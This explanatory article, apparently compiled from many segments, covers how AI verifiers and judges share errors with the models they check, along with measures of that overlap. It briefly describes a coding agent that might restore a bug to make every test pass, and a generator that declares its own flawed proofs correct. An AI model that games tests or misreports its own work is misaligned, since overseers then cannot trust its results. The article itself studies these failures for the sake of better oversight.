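# Reducing Shared Errors Between AI Generators and Verifiers: Model Diversity and External Checks

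## What goes wrong when a model's work is checked by a similar model?

Large language models now produce more programs, proofs, reports and long sequences of actions than people can read, so developers leave much of the checking to software. Sometimes this is an ordinary program that compares an answer with a key. Often it is a second language model, or the same model with a different instruction. Using a model is cheap and quick, but whatever caused one model to make a mistake may also cause a similar model to approve it.

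The generator is the model that produces an answer, program, task or test. The verifier is the model, program, set of tests or person that decides whether to accept the result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, groups automatic verifiers by what they do with an output. Answer checkers extract the final answer and compare it with a reference answer. Execution-based checkers run the output, for instance a program against its tests. Model-based verifiers are language models that read the output and judge it.

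### Acceptance, rejection and ground truth

Ground truth is whether an output is actually correct, regardless of the verifier's verdict. Comparing verdicts with ground truth gives four cases. The invented counts below are for a generator that produces 1,000 outputs, 800 of them correct.

| | Output is correct | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 760 correct acceptances | 60 false acceptances |
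| Verifier rejects | 40 false rejections | 140 correct rejections |

Each kind of error has its own rate, with its own denominator:

$$\text{false acceptance rate} = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{60}{200} = 30\%$$

$$\text{false rejection rate} = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{40}{800} = 5\%$$

Many papers call these the false-positive and false-negative rates. Others, such as *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026), report their complements, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts (95% here), and specificity is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects (70% here).

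The false acceptance rate is easy to confuse with the share of errors among accepted outputs, which is 60 out of 820 in the table, or about 7%. That share depends on the generator as well as the verifier. If a better generator got 960 of 1,000 outputs right and the verifier's two rates stayed the same, the verifier would accept 912 correct outputs and 12 wrong ones. The share would drop to 1.3%, even though the verifier would be no better at catching mistakes.

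False acceptance is the more treacherous of the two errors. A false rejection wastes a good answer, but the generator can try again. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) uses the term "silent false positive" for the acceptance of a wrong output, and the adjective is apt: the output simply joins the correct ones, and nothing prompts anyone to look at it again. A pass is also weaker evidence than a failure. As *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) puts the point for programs and their tests, failing a check is evidence that a solution is wrong, while passing means only that the available checks detected no failure. (When the verifier is a model, even a rejection may be mistaken.)

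In practice, developers have no direct access to ground truth, so they use a stand-in, such as an answer key or an expert's label, which can be wrong or incomplete. What counts as correct is also partly a choice. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a correct answer reached through flawed steps. Accepting it is a false acceptance if the reasoning matters, but not if only the answer does.

### Where developers use model verifiers

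People use models as verifiers mainly because of cost. Expert labels take time and money, as Lee and colleagues note, and a new question may have no label at all. Model verifiers now do four jobs in particular.

To filter training data, developers generate a large number of examples, have a model judge them, and train on those that pass. If the judge wrongly accepts an example, the next model is trained on the mistake. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) generated 4,413 trajectories, which are records of the steps an AI agent takes in carrying out a task, and kept the 2,871 that its judge, the model GLM-5.2, accepted. The paper tested the judge by having another model, GPT-6 Sol, assess a sample of 100 trajectories, but a mistake that both models made would count as agreement.

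Model verifiers also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, says simple rules and test cases are enough for tasks that are easy to verify. For tasks that are harder to verify, the developers wrote grading criteria and had the model in training judge its own attempts, with a small amount of human annotation. When the judge accepts a wrong answer, training makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

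After training, a verifier can also choose among answers. In best-of-N sampling, the generator answers the same question N times, the verifier scores each answer, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) describes the same practice for agents, where the verifier scores whole trajectories instead of answers.

Finally, models grade answers on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare systems. Scale Labs uses OpenAI's o3-mini to extract each model's answer on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard academic questions, and compare it with the reference answer. Sometimes the same verifier is used for both training and grading. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), a small Llama model reads the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, then replies "YES" or "NO". The researchers use these verdicts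 both as the reward in training and as the measure of success, so an error in the judge could raise both together. To guard against this, they had two judges from other model families re-judge some of the outputs.

These judges only have to compare an answer with a reference. A judge without a reference has to find the flaw itself, using what it learned in training, and similarity to the generator does the most damage there. Mathematical proofs are one example, because a proof has no final number to look up. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored, then used it to reward a proof generator and to label new proofs for the verifier's own further training. In their final experiments, a single model wrote the proofs, judged them and selected the best, and mathematicians then assessed the selected proofs. The researchers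 trained the generator to judge its own work because, without that training, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

### A leap-year function that passes its own test

The following example is invented. A programmer asks a model for a function that decides whether a year is a leap year in the Gregorian calendar, along with a test. The model writes this:

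```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

def test_century_year():
    assert is_leap(1900) == True
```

The expression `year % 4` gives the remainder after division by 4, so the function returns `True` for every year divisible by 4. But according to the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years*, century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. So 1600 and 2000 are leap years, but 1700, 1800, 1900 and 2100 are not.

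When the programmer runs the test, the function returns `True` because 1900 is divisible by 4. The test also expects `True`, so it passes even though both the code and the test are wrong. If a passing test is the condition for release, the faulty code can now be released.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes the mechanism in general terms. Let S be the specification, here the Gregorian rule, and let Ŝ be the model's reading of it, here "every fourth year". The model derives both the program and the tests from Ŝ, so passing the tests shows that the program matches Ŝ. That is evidence that the program meets S only if Ŝ is correct, which nobody has checked. A test oracle is whatever supplies a test's expected result, and here the oracle is the same misreading that produced the code. Sion and April conclude that a builder's own tests should never count as sufficient evidence,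 a principle they call "no self-certification".

The faulty test can also make the verifier reject a correct program. If a colleague fixes the function so that it returns `False` for 1900, the test fails. A coding agent told to make every test pass might well put the bug back.

If the model had tested only 2023 and 2024, the failure would be different because its tests would be correct but too few. The faulty function would still pass, but more tests from the same model might help. Once the model has the wrong rule for century years, extra tests of those years only add more wrong expectations.

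Having the same model write the tests in a fresh session, without seeing the code, is not enough to prevent shared errors. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), on programs for industrial controllers, uses this arrangement and fixes the tests before any code exists. This stops the test-writer from copying the code's behavior and the code-writer from aiming at the tests. But both sessions use the same model and specification, so the same misunderstanding can still appear in both the code and the tests. Two different models may have this problem to a lesser degree if they learned from largely the same text.

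### Random error and shared error

Asking an unreliable verifier again helps with some kinds of error but not others. The JCGM, the international committee for guides in metrology (the science of measurement), defines random error as the part that varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement, and systematic error as the part that stays constant or varies predictably. Averaging removes only the random part. A University of North Carolina glossary describes the true value as what the average of an increasing number of measurements approaches if they have no systematic errors.

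The same arithmetic applies to verdicts. Suppose a model verifier accepts a particular wrong output with probability q each time it looks, and that its separate looks are independent. If it looks n times (an odd number) and the majority decides, the probability of false acceptance is

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

With q = 0.3, the verifier accepts the wrong output 30% of the time after one look, 22% after three, and 8% after eleven. Suppose a second verifier always accepts the same 30% of wrong outputs and always rejects the rest. Its false acceptance rate is also 30% after one look, but more looks don't reduce it. One pass over the data can't distinguish the two verifiers, even though only the first is easy to repair.

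Between the extremes, voting can make the verifier more likely to accept a wrong output. When q is 0.7, a single vote accepts the wrong output 70% of the time, but a majority of eleven accepts it 92% of the time, because the majority usually matches the verifier's most likely verdict. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) concludes that once the votes have averaged out the noise, more votes cannot correct the errors that a judge makes consistently.

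An error is shared when the generator makes a mistake and the verifier overlooks it on the same item. A verifier might consistently approve a certain wrong formula in chemistry, but this would do no harm if the generator never wrote that formula. Two copies of one model are likely to share errors because they have the same gaps. Researchers can measure the overlap by comparing how often two checkers err together with how often they would if their errors were independent. In the leap-year example, the overlap is complete, so the test passes no matter how many times the programmer runs it.

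### What each countermeasure would need to expose the fault

If repetition does not help, the check has to add something the generator lacked. A verifier from another model family, meaning a different developer or a different base model, can add the century rule (century years are leap years only if divisible by 400), but only if it has learned the rule and applies it when reading the test. If it also takes 1900 for a leap year, it will miss the error despite its different origin.

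A panel of several models is more likely than a single model to include one that applies the rule, but that model's objection also has to decide the panel's verdict. Under majority voting, three members of a five-model panel would have to object. If any member can veto, one objection is enough, but the panel will wrongly reject more work.

An interpreter, the software that runs the code, can't expose the fault if the test stays the same. It computes `True`, compares it with the expected value of `True`, and reports a pass. Exposing the fault requires an expected value from another source, such as the leap-year function in Python's standard calendar library, which returns `False` for 1900. That source must be correct for the year being tested. Excel wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, an error that Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* traces to Lotus 1-2-3,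 an older program whose date system Microsoft adopted for compatibility. Comparing the function with Excel would therefore miss the fault at 1900 but reveal it at 2100, which Excel handles correctly.

A retrieved document can supply the correct rule, and the Naval Observatory's page even mentions 1900. But the verifier has to look up the rule even though a passing test gives it no reason to. It then has to find a page that includes the exception, not just "every four years", and apply the exception to the test as well as the code.

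A trusted label could be a single line saying that 1900 was not a leap year, written by someone who looked it up. Labels for 2023, 2024 and 2000 would be just as trustworthy but would not expose the error, because the faulty function gets all three right. The labels also have to stay separate from what they check. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) describes a test that compared a table produced by software with a table written by hand. When the developers deleted the handwritten table, the test compared the software's output with itself, and 49 assertions passed without testing anything. The developers restored the check by writing out every expected value by hand.

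A human auditor has to pick this function out of everything the model wrote and then doubt a test that passes. Trying a few years at random would probably miss the error. The Gregorian calendar has 97 leap years in every 400 and the faulty function gives 100, so it is wrong about only three. Twenty different years drawn at random from the 400 would include at least one of those three about 14% of the time. An auditor who remembers the century rule, or looks it up, can test 1900 directly.

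## How is the overlap between two checkers' errors measured?

Suppose two verifiers each accept 20% of wrong outputs, and a developer releases an output only if both accept it. The pair could let through anywhere from none to 20% of the wrong outputs, depending on how many they both accept. You can't work out this overlap from their separate error rates. Researchers measure it in several ways, and a group of models can look safe by one measure and unsafe by another.

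### False agreement

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study a simple case in which two models separately judge the same fixed list of claims. False agreement occurs when both accept the same false claim. For each false claim, let E₁ be 1 if the first model accepts the claim and 0 if it rejects it, and define E₂ the same way for the second model. The averages of E₁ and E₂ over the false claims are the two models' false acceptance rates, p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both models accept the claim, so its average is the false-agreement rate, FA.

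The covariance of two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

$$\text{Cov}(E_1, E_2) = \text{FA} - p_1 p_2$$

The Pearson correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A variable that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Writing σ₁ = √(p₁(1−p₁)) for the first model's standard deviation and σ₂ = √(p₂(1−p₂)) for the second's, and rearranging, gives

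$$\text{FA} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The table below uses invented error rates but measured correlations. Using one of their methods, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models within a family and 0.26 for pairs across families.

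| False acceptance rates | ρ | Chance term | Correlation term | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 0.36 | 4.0% | 5.8% | 9.8% |
| 20% and 20% | 0.26 | 4.0% | 4.2% | 8.2% |
| 20% and 10% | 0.36 | 2.0% | 4.3% | 6.3% |

In this example, halving one model's error rate reduces false agreement about twice as much as the drop in correlation does. The correlation would have to fall to roughly 0.15 to bring false agreement down to 6.3% through diversity alone. A more diverse partner can also be less accurate. If the partner in the second row accepted 26% of false claims instead of 20%, false agreement would return to 9.8%.

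In the first row, the second model accepts 20% of all false claims but 49% of those that the first model accepts (9.8 divided by 20). A verifier's overall error rate can therefore be much lower than its error rate on the generator's mistakes, which are the ones it needs to catch. The formula describes judgments of fixed claims, but Gorbett and colleagues caution that errors may correlate more when one model judges text that the other has written.

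The two error rates also limit how large or small the overlap can be. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds:

$$\text{FA} \le \min(p_1, p_2) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{FA} \ge \max(0,\; p_1 + p_2 - 1)$$

The upper bound holds because the models can't share more errors than the better one makes. The lower bound is above zero only when the two rates add up to more than 100%. For example, two models that each accept 60% of false claims must both accept at least 20% of them. Many of the models in the study leaned toward answering "yes", and the lower bound was positive for just over half of the pairs when the researchers used the models' plain answers. The range is wide for more accurate models. With error rates of 10% and 5%, false agreement is 0.5% if the errors are independent and 5% if they overlap completely.

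Correlation has a ceiling too. At 10% and 5%, ρ cannot exceed 0.69, because the weaker model must make some errors that the better one doesn't. The same ρ can therefore mean different degrees of overlap for different pairs, so Gorbett and colleagues also report it as a fraction of its maximum. Another of their measures, coverage, is the share of the better model's errors that the other model exposes by disagreeing:

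$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{FA}}{\min(p_1, p_2)}$$

Coverage is 51% in the first row of the table and 37% in the third. Fewer false claims get past the more accurate pair, but the two models' disagreements reveal a smaller share of the better model's remaining mistakes.

The researchers also used the formula to compare two ways of getting verdicts from 15 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). One was the model's yes-or-no answer, and the other was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. When they set both methods to accept the same share of claims, false agreement averaged 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for the probes. The chance term fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation term fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%, so almost all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy rather than from more independent errors.

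### Comparing wrong answers

Two verifiers that can only accept or reject an item always agree when both are wrong, but two models answering a multiple-choice question can choose different wrong options. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on questions that both get wrong. It leaves out questions that both get right, because the models agree on those whether or not they have anything else in common.

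The match rate needs to be compared with the rate expected by chance. On questions with four options, two models that pick at random among the three wrong ones will match a third of the time. On another set of questions, most of which had ten options, Kim and colleagues put the chance level at 12.7%. A 40% match rate would be barely above chance on the first set and about three times chance on the second. These baselines treat all wrong options as equally likely, but some are more tempting than others, so even models that err independently may match more often.

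The measure leaves out how often both models are wrong. Suppose two models are both wrong on 10 of 1,000 questions and give the same wrong answer on 9 of them, while another two are both wrong on 200 and give the same wrong answer on 100. The first pair has the higher rate, 90% against 50%, but the second shares 100 wrong answers instead of 9. The measure is useless for accept-or-reject verdicts, because two models that are both wrong must have given the same verdict.

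*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) combines right and wrong answers in one score, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). CAPA extends an older measure called error consistency, which counts how often two models are both right or both wrong and subtracts the agreement that their accuracies would produce by chance. For example, two independent models that are each 90% accurate would both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%.

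CAPA makes two changes. Different wrong answers count as disagreement, and the score uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice. The observed agreement is

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{o \in O(x)} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

where D is the set of questions, O(x) is the set of options for question x, and p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities the two models give to option o. This is the chance that the models would match if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The agreement expected by chance is

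$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}$$

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The second term assumes that independent models spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is the observed excess as a share of the largest possible excess:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

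A score of zero means the models agree as much as independent models with the same accuracy would, and a positive score means they agree more.

Goel and colleagues work through an example with two questions, each with options A and B. The first model gives A a probability of 0.9 on the first question and 0.8 on the second. The second model gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The correct answer is A on the first question and B on the second. Observed agreement is 0.61, chance agreement is about 0.51, and CAPA is 0.21. Error consistency is 1.00 because both models prefer A on both questions, so they are both right on the first and both wrong on the second. Goel and colleagues consider that an overestimate because it ignores the difference in the models' confidence. But if a developer sets both models to always return their most likely answer, the models will make the same mistake every time, and 1.00 is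 the better description.

CAPA is also designed to remove the effect of accuracy, so it cannot show how many mistakes a pair shares. Two excellent models can get the same score as two poor ones. The version for more than two models averages over pairs.

### The effective number of votes

For a panel, the usual summary is the effective number of votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates it with a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

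$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\varphi}$$

Here k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between their errors over all pairs. The phi coefficient, φ, is the Pearson correlation for variables that take only the values 0 and 1, so it is the same quantity as ρ above. To derive the formula, suppose the k judges' errors all have variance σ² and every pair has correlation φ. Their average error then has variance σ²(1 + (k−1)φ)/k. For n independent judges, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula.

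A panel of k judges counts as k independent votes if their errors are uncorrelated and as one if they are perfectly correlated. In between, the number of votes approaches 1/φ̄ as the panel grows, where φ̄ is the average correlation. If φ̄ is 0.25, five judges count as 2.5 votes and a hundred count as 3.9, and no panel can exceed four. Kohli's panel of nine counted as about two.

An average over pairs can hide the fact that some judges' errors are much more correlated than others'. For a panel with three copies of one judge and a fourth judge whose errors are unrelated to theirs, the formula gives 1.6 independent votes, but dropping two of the copies would leave two. Kohli checks for unequal correlations by dividing k by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which gave nearly the same answer for the nine judges (2.16 against 2.18).

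The effective number of votes does not measure the judges' accuracy. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that it does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. In their data, on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark with known preferred answers, five small open-weight judges counted as 2.8 effective votes, and their majority was right 70.5% of the time. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI counted as only 1.4 effective votes, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time.

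The average correlation between judges' errors can even fall while the panel's majority vote becomes less reliable. Hossain and colleagues describe panels in which this can happen because a subgroup of judges develops a weakness of its own. These judges err together more often, but their errors correlate less with those of the other judges, which can lower the average over all pairs.

### When every checker is wrong

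The co-failure rate, β, is the share of items on which every model in a group is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that β limits the accuracy of any system that has to return one of its members' answers, whether it takes a vote or sends each question to a chosen model. When all the members are wrong, the system must be wrong too, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β and may be much lower.

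For two checkers, the error rates and the correlation determine β, just as they determine false agreement. For three or more they do not. Chen proves this with an example in which three checkers, A, B and C, are each wrong half the time. In one version the number of wrong checkers is always even, and in the other it is always odd. The four possible patterns in each version are equally likely:

| | Which checkers are wrong (probability ¼ each) | A is wrong | A and B are both wrong | All three are wrong |
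|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always even | none; A and B; A and C; B and C | ½ | ¼ | 0 |
| Always odd | A; B; C; A, B and C | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |

In both versions, any two checkers are both wrong a quarter of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent (½ × ½). Every pairwise correlation is therefore zero, and the Kish formula gives three independent votes. Yet the three checkers never all fail together in the first version, and they do so a quarter of the time in the second. Error rates and pairwise correlations alone are not enough to distinguish the two versions.

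The example also shows that pairwise error data doesn't determine how often a majority vote is wrong. In the even version, two of the three checkers are wrong 75% of the time, so the majority is wrong that often even though β is zero. In the odd version, the majority is wrong only when all three fail, which happens 25% of the time. A system that could always find a correct checker when there was one would do better in the even version, where all three never fail together.

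Real models are unlikely to follow an odd-or-even rule, but Chen describes a more plausible way for pairs to mislead. Suppose a share π of questions defeats every model, and on the rest each model errs independently with probability α₀. For m models the co-failure rate is

$$\beta(m) = \pi + (1-\pi)\,\alpha_0^{\,m}$$

If all models fail on 5% of questions (π) and each fails independently on 20% of the rest (α₀), two models fail together on 8.8% of questions and ten models on 5.0%. Adding more models cannot bring the rate below 5%. The correlation between any two models' errors is only 0.17, and a standard statistical model fitted to these pairwise correlations would wrongly predict that joint failure approaches zero as the group grows. Among 67 real models answering mathematics problems, Chen found that joint failure was about 2.5 times as common as such a statistical model predicted.

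One can measure the overlap directly by counting how often both checkers fail on the same question in a set with known answers. This takes a fair number of questions because shared failures are rare. Even if none occur in 130 questions, the true rate could still be nearly 3%.

### What can be known without labels

All of these measures except the observed part of CAPA require someone to know which answers are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues give a way to prove a minimum amount of shared error without that knowledge. Their method uses pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If two models both accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is. The share of pairs on which this happens, called the consistency floor, is a lower bound on false agreement.

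In the paper's illustration, two models judge 100 such pairs of a true and a false claim, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. False agreement is 10%, and the floor is 6%. Anyone can identify those 6 cases without doing the arithmetic.

The other 4 stay hidden because at least one model has made a consistent error, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one. When both models do this, Gorbett and colleagues call it a shared flip. For example, two models that have both learned that every fourth year is a leap year would accept "1900 was a leap year" and reject "1900 was not a leap year". Two models that know the century rule would do the reverse. Each pair accepts one claim and rejects its opposite, so only someone who knows the calendar can tell which pair is wrong.

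For the same reason, no other way of counting the verdicts can raise the floor. If two models accept only one claim in common, they share an error if it is false and none if it is true. Without labels or further assumptions, either is possible for every pair. The floor assumes as few shared errors as possible, and assuming as many as possible gives a ceiling, which is the rate at which the two models accept a common claim. That ceiling is too high to be much use. Its median on the four datasets was between 71% and 94% when the researchers used the models' answers, while median false agreement was between 2% and 33%.

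The share of false agreement that the floor accounts for depends on how consistent the models are. With the models' ordinary answers, it was 71% to 98%, depending on the dataset, partly because models that lean toward "yes" often accept both claims. After the researchers corrected for that tendency, the range was 30% to 78%. Probes trained on both claims of each pair learn to give opposite verdicts, and for them the range was 5% to 77%. A low floor can therefore mean that two models share few errors, or that they share many and never contradict themselves.

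The two statements in each pair also have to contradict each other. "The committee met in May" and "The committee met in June" could both be true, and if they are, two models that accept both would add to the floor without making a mistake. Gorbett and colleagues built their pairs from the structure of existing datasets, but a developer checking new material would have to generate them.

The older Dawid–Skene method estimates each checker's error rate from patterns of agreement alone. It assumes that checkers err independently once the true answer is fixed, so when two models accept the same false claim, it counts their agreement as evidence that the claim is true. Gorbett and colleagues used the method to estimate an upper limit on false agreement. On a dataset of film reviews, the actual rate exceeded that limit for 51 of 78 pairs of models.

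## Do models from different developers make the same mistakes?

Models from different developers make the same mistakes far more often than they would by chance. Kim and colleagues made the largest measurement, using answers that two public leaderboards had already collected. One, run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, covers open-weight models. The other, Stanford University's HELM, also covers commercial models. The agreement rates in the table are averages over all pairs of models.

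| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong option when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Chance level | 13% | 33% |
| Added by a shared company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added by a shared base architecture | 7.6 points | no data |
| Added when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.6 points |

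The last three rows come from a regression, which estimates how much each feature adds while the others stay the same. On HELM, being from the same company adds much less to shared errors than accuracy does. Two accurate models from different companies choose the same wrong option more often than two models of average accuracy from the same company. Picking a second model from another company would therefore leave most of the shared errors.

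Using models from different companies also doesn't guarantee different errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two.

The pattern extends beyond multiple-choice tests. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well resumes fitted job descriptions, then compared the models' ratings with their own. The errors of a typical pair of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. In a simulation, 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people independently, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, but the result shows that 20 separate decisions can add little when the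 models behind them agree.

### How shared errors distort a judge's scores

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. A model's score then differs from its true accuracy by

$$P(\text{both wrong, same answer}) - P(\text{judge wrong, model right})$$

Suppose the judge is wrong on 20 of 100 questions. A weak model gets 4 of those 20 right and repeats the judge's wrong answer on 9, so its score is 5 points too high. A strong model gets 12 right and repeats the wrong answer on 5, so its score is 7 points too low. These counts are invented, but the real judges also overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

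Goel and colleagues tested judges that had to decide without an answer key whether a written answer was correct. Nine judges assessed 39 models on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that covers 14 subjects. The models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, and the researchers used those answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge on the CAPA scale. The scores a judge gave had an average correlation of 0.84 with the models' similarity to that judge.

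Part of that correlation is legitimate, because better models tend to resemble good judges and also deserve higher scores. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to be correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

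Similarity also matters when one model's labels are used to train another. In weak-to-strong training, a larger model learns from a smaller model's labels and can end up more accurate than the smaller one. Goel and colleagues tested 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. On average, the larger model started at 75.1% accuracy, while the smaller one, already trained on the task, was at 79.2%. After training on the smaller model's labels, the larger one reached 82.5%.

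The gains were larger when the two models were less similar (a correlation of −0.85 between gain and similarity). Much of this reflected the accuracy gap between teacher and student, and controlling for that gap weakened the correlation to −0.35. The researchers also found more direct evidence that the student learned things it would otherwise have missed. They trained a second copy of the student on correct labels and looked at the test questions that this copy got wrong but the teacher got right. The student trained by the teacher answered 42% of them correctly.

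Goel and colleagues call both the judging and the training results correlational. To show causation, they would need a way to make one model less similar to another without making it less capable.

### Have the errors kept converging?

In 2025, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Average similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. This agrees with the accuracy effect in Kim and colleagues' regression.

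Studies from 2026 show that the overlap persists in newer models. Chen tested 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mix of easier benchmarks, errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. In a larger group, all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems.

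*The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 accepted the same false statements more often than expected by chance on all three datasets it compared. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a similar overlap between Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text, and language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Where Jev was most confident but disagreed with the human label, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched Jev's, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three developers repeated those errors too.

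Models from different developers also make similar errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The average correlation was still 0.78 on the 414 questions left after the researchers removed those whose answers the models may have seen in training. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, though on different questions.

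It is less clear whether the overlap is still growing with capability. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The models grouped by capability rather than by developer, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the grouping also counts shared correct answers. With accuracies of 87% and 91%, Opus and Gemini would agree on at least 77% of the questions even if they shared no mistakes.

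Two other results point away from a continuing rise. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each:

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
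| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

Opus, the top tier, had the smallest excess, which was not statistically significant. With so few questions, the differences between the three models mean little. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had nearly uncorrelated errors (0.12) across 62 tasks, while the weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. This reverses the 2025 trend, but the evidence for the top models comes from a single pair.

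### Similar answers and shared mistakes

Models can give similar answers without being wrong. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five leading models gave yes-or-no verdicts on 100 moral scenarios. Their agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Moral scenarios often have no answer key, so this agreement does not show that the models share errors.

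Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked which kind of similarity goes with shared mistakes. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared each pair of models in two ways, by meaning, as is usual, and by file compression, since two texts with similar phrasing and structure take up less space when compressed together. They then scrambled the characters of each response and repeated the measurement to subtract the effects of length and character mix.

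They tested both measures against shared wrong answers on ten benchmarks. With accuracy held fixed, differences in meaning had almost no correlation with which models failed together (−0.02). Differences in structure were a better predictor. With both accuracy and meaning held fixed, their average correlation with shared wrong answers was −0.22, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. This is still a weak signal, explaining about 5% of the remaining variation in rank. A developer who picks a second model because its answers read differently may gain some independence, but has to check for it on questions with known answers.

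### Wrong answer keys

Some apparent shared errors are mistakes in the benchmark. If the answer key is wrong, all models that answer correctly are marked as making the same error.

A few wrong answer keys can make more accurate models seem more likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 four-option questions have the wrong key, and that models err independently and choose among the wrong options at random. If every key were correct, any two models would give the same answer on a third of the questions that both get wrong. With the faulty keys, two models that are really 70% accurate give the same answer on 38% of the questions marked wrong for both, and two that are 95% accurate do so on 87%. The more accurate models really share only two or three wrong questions, so most of the questions marked wrong for both are the 18 or so that both answer correctly but that have a faulty key.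 CAPA, if it uses only the models' top choices, also rises from 0.03 for the less accurate pair to 0.26 for the more accurate pair.

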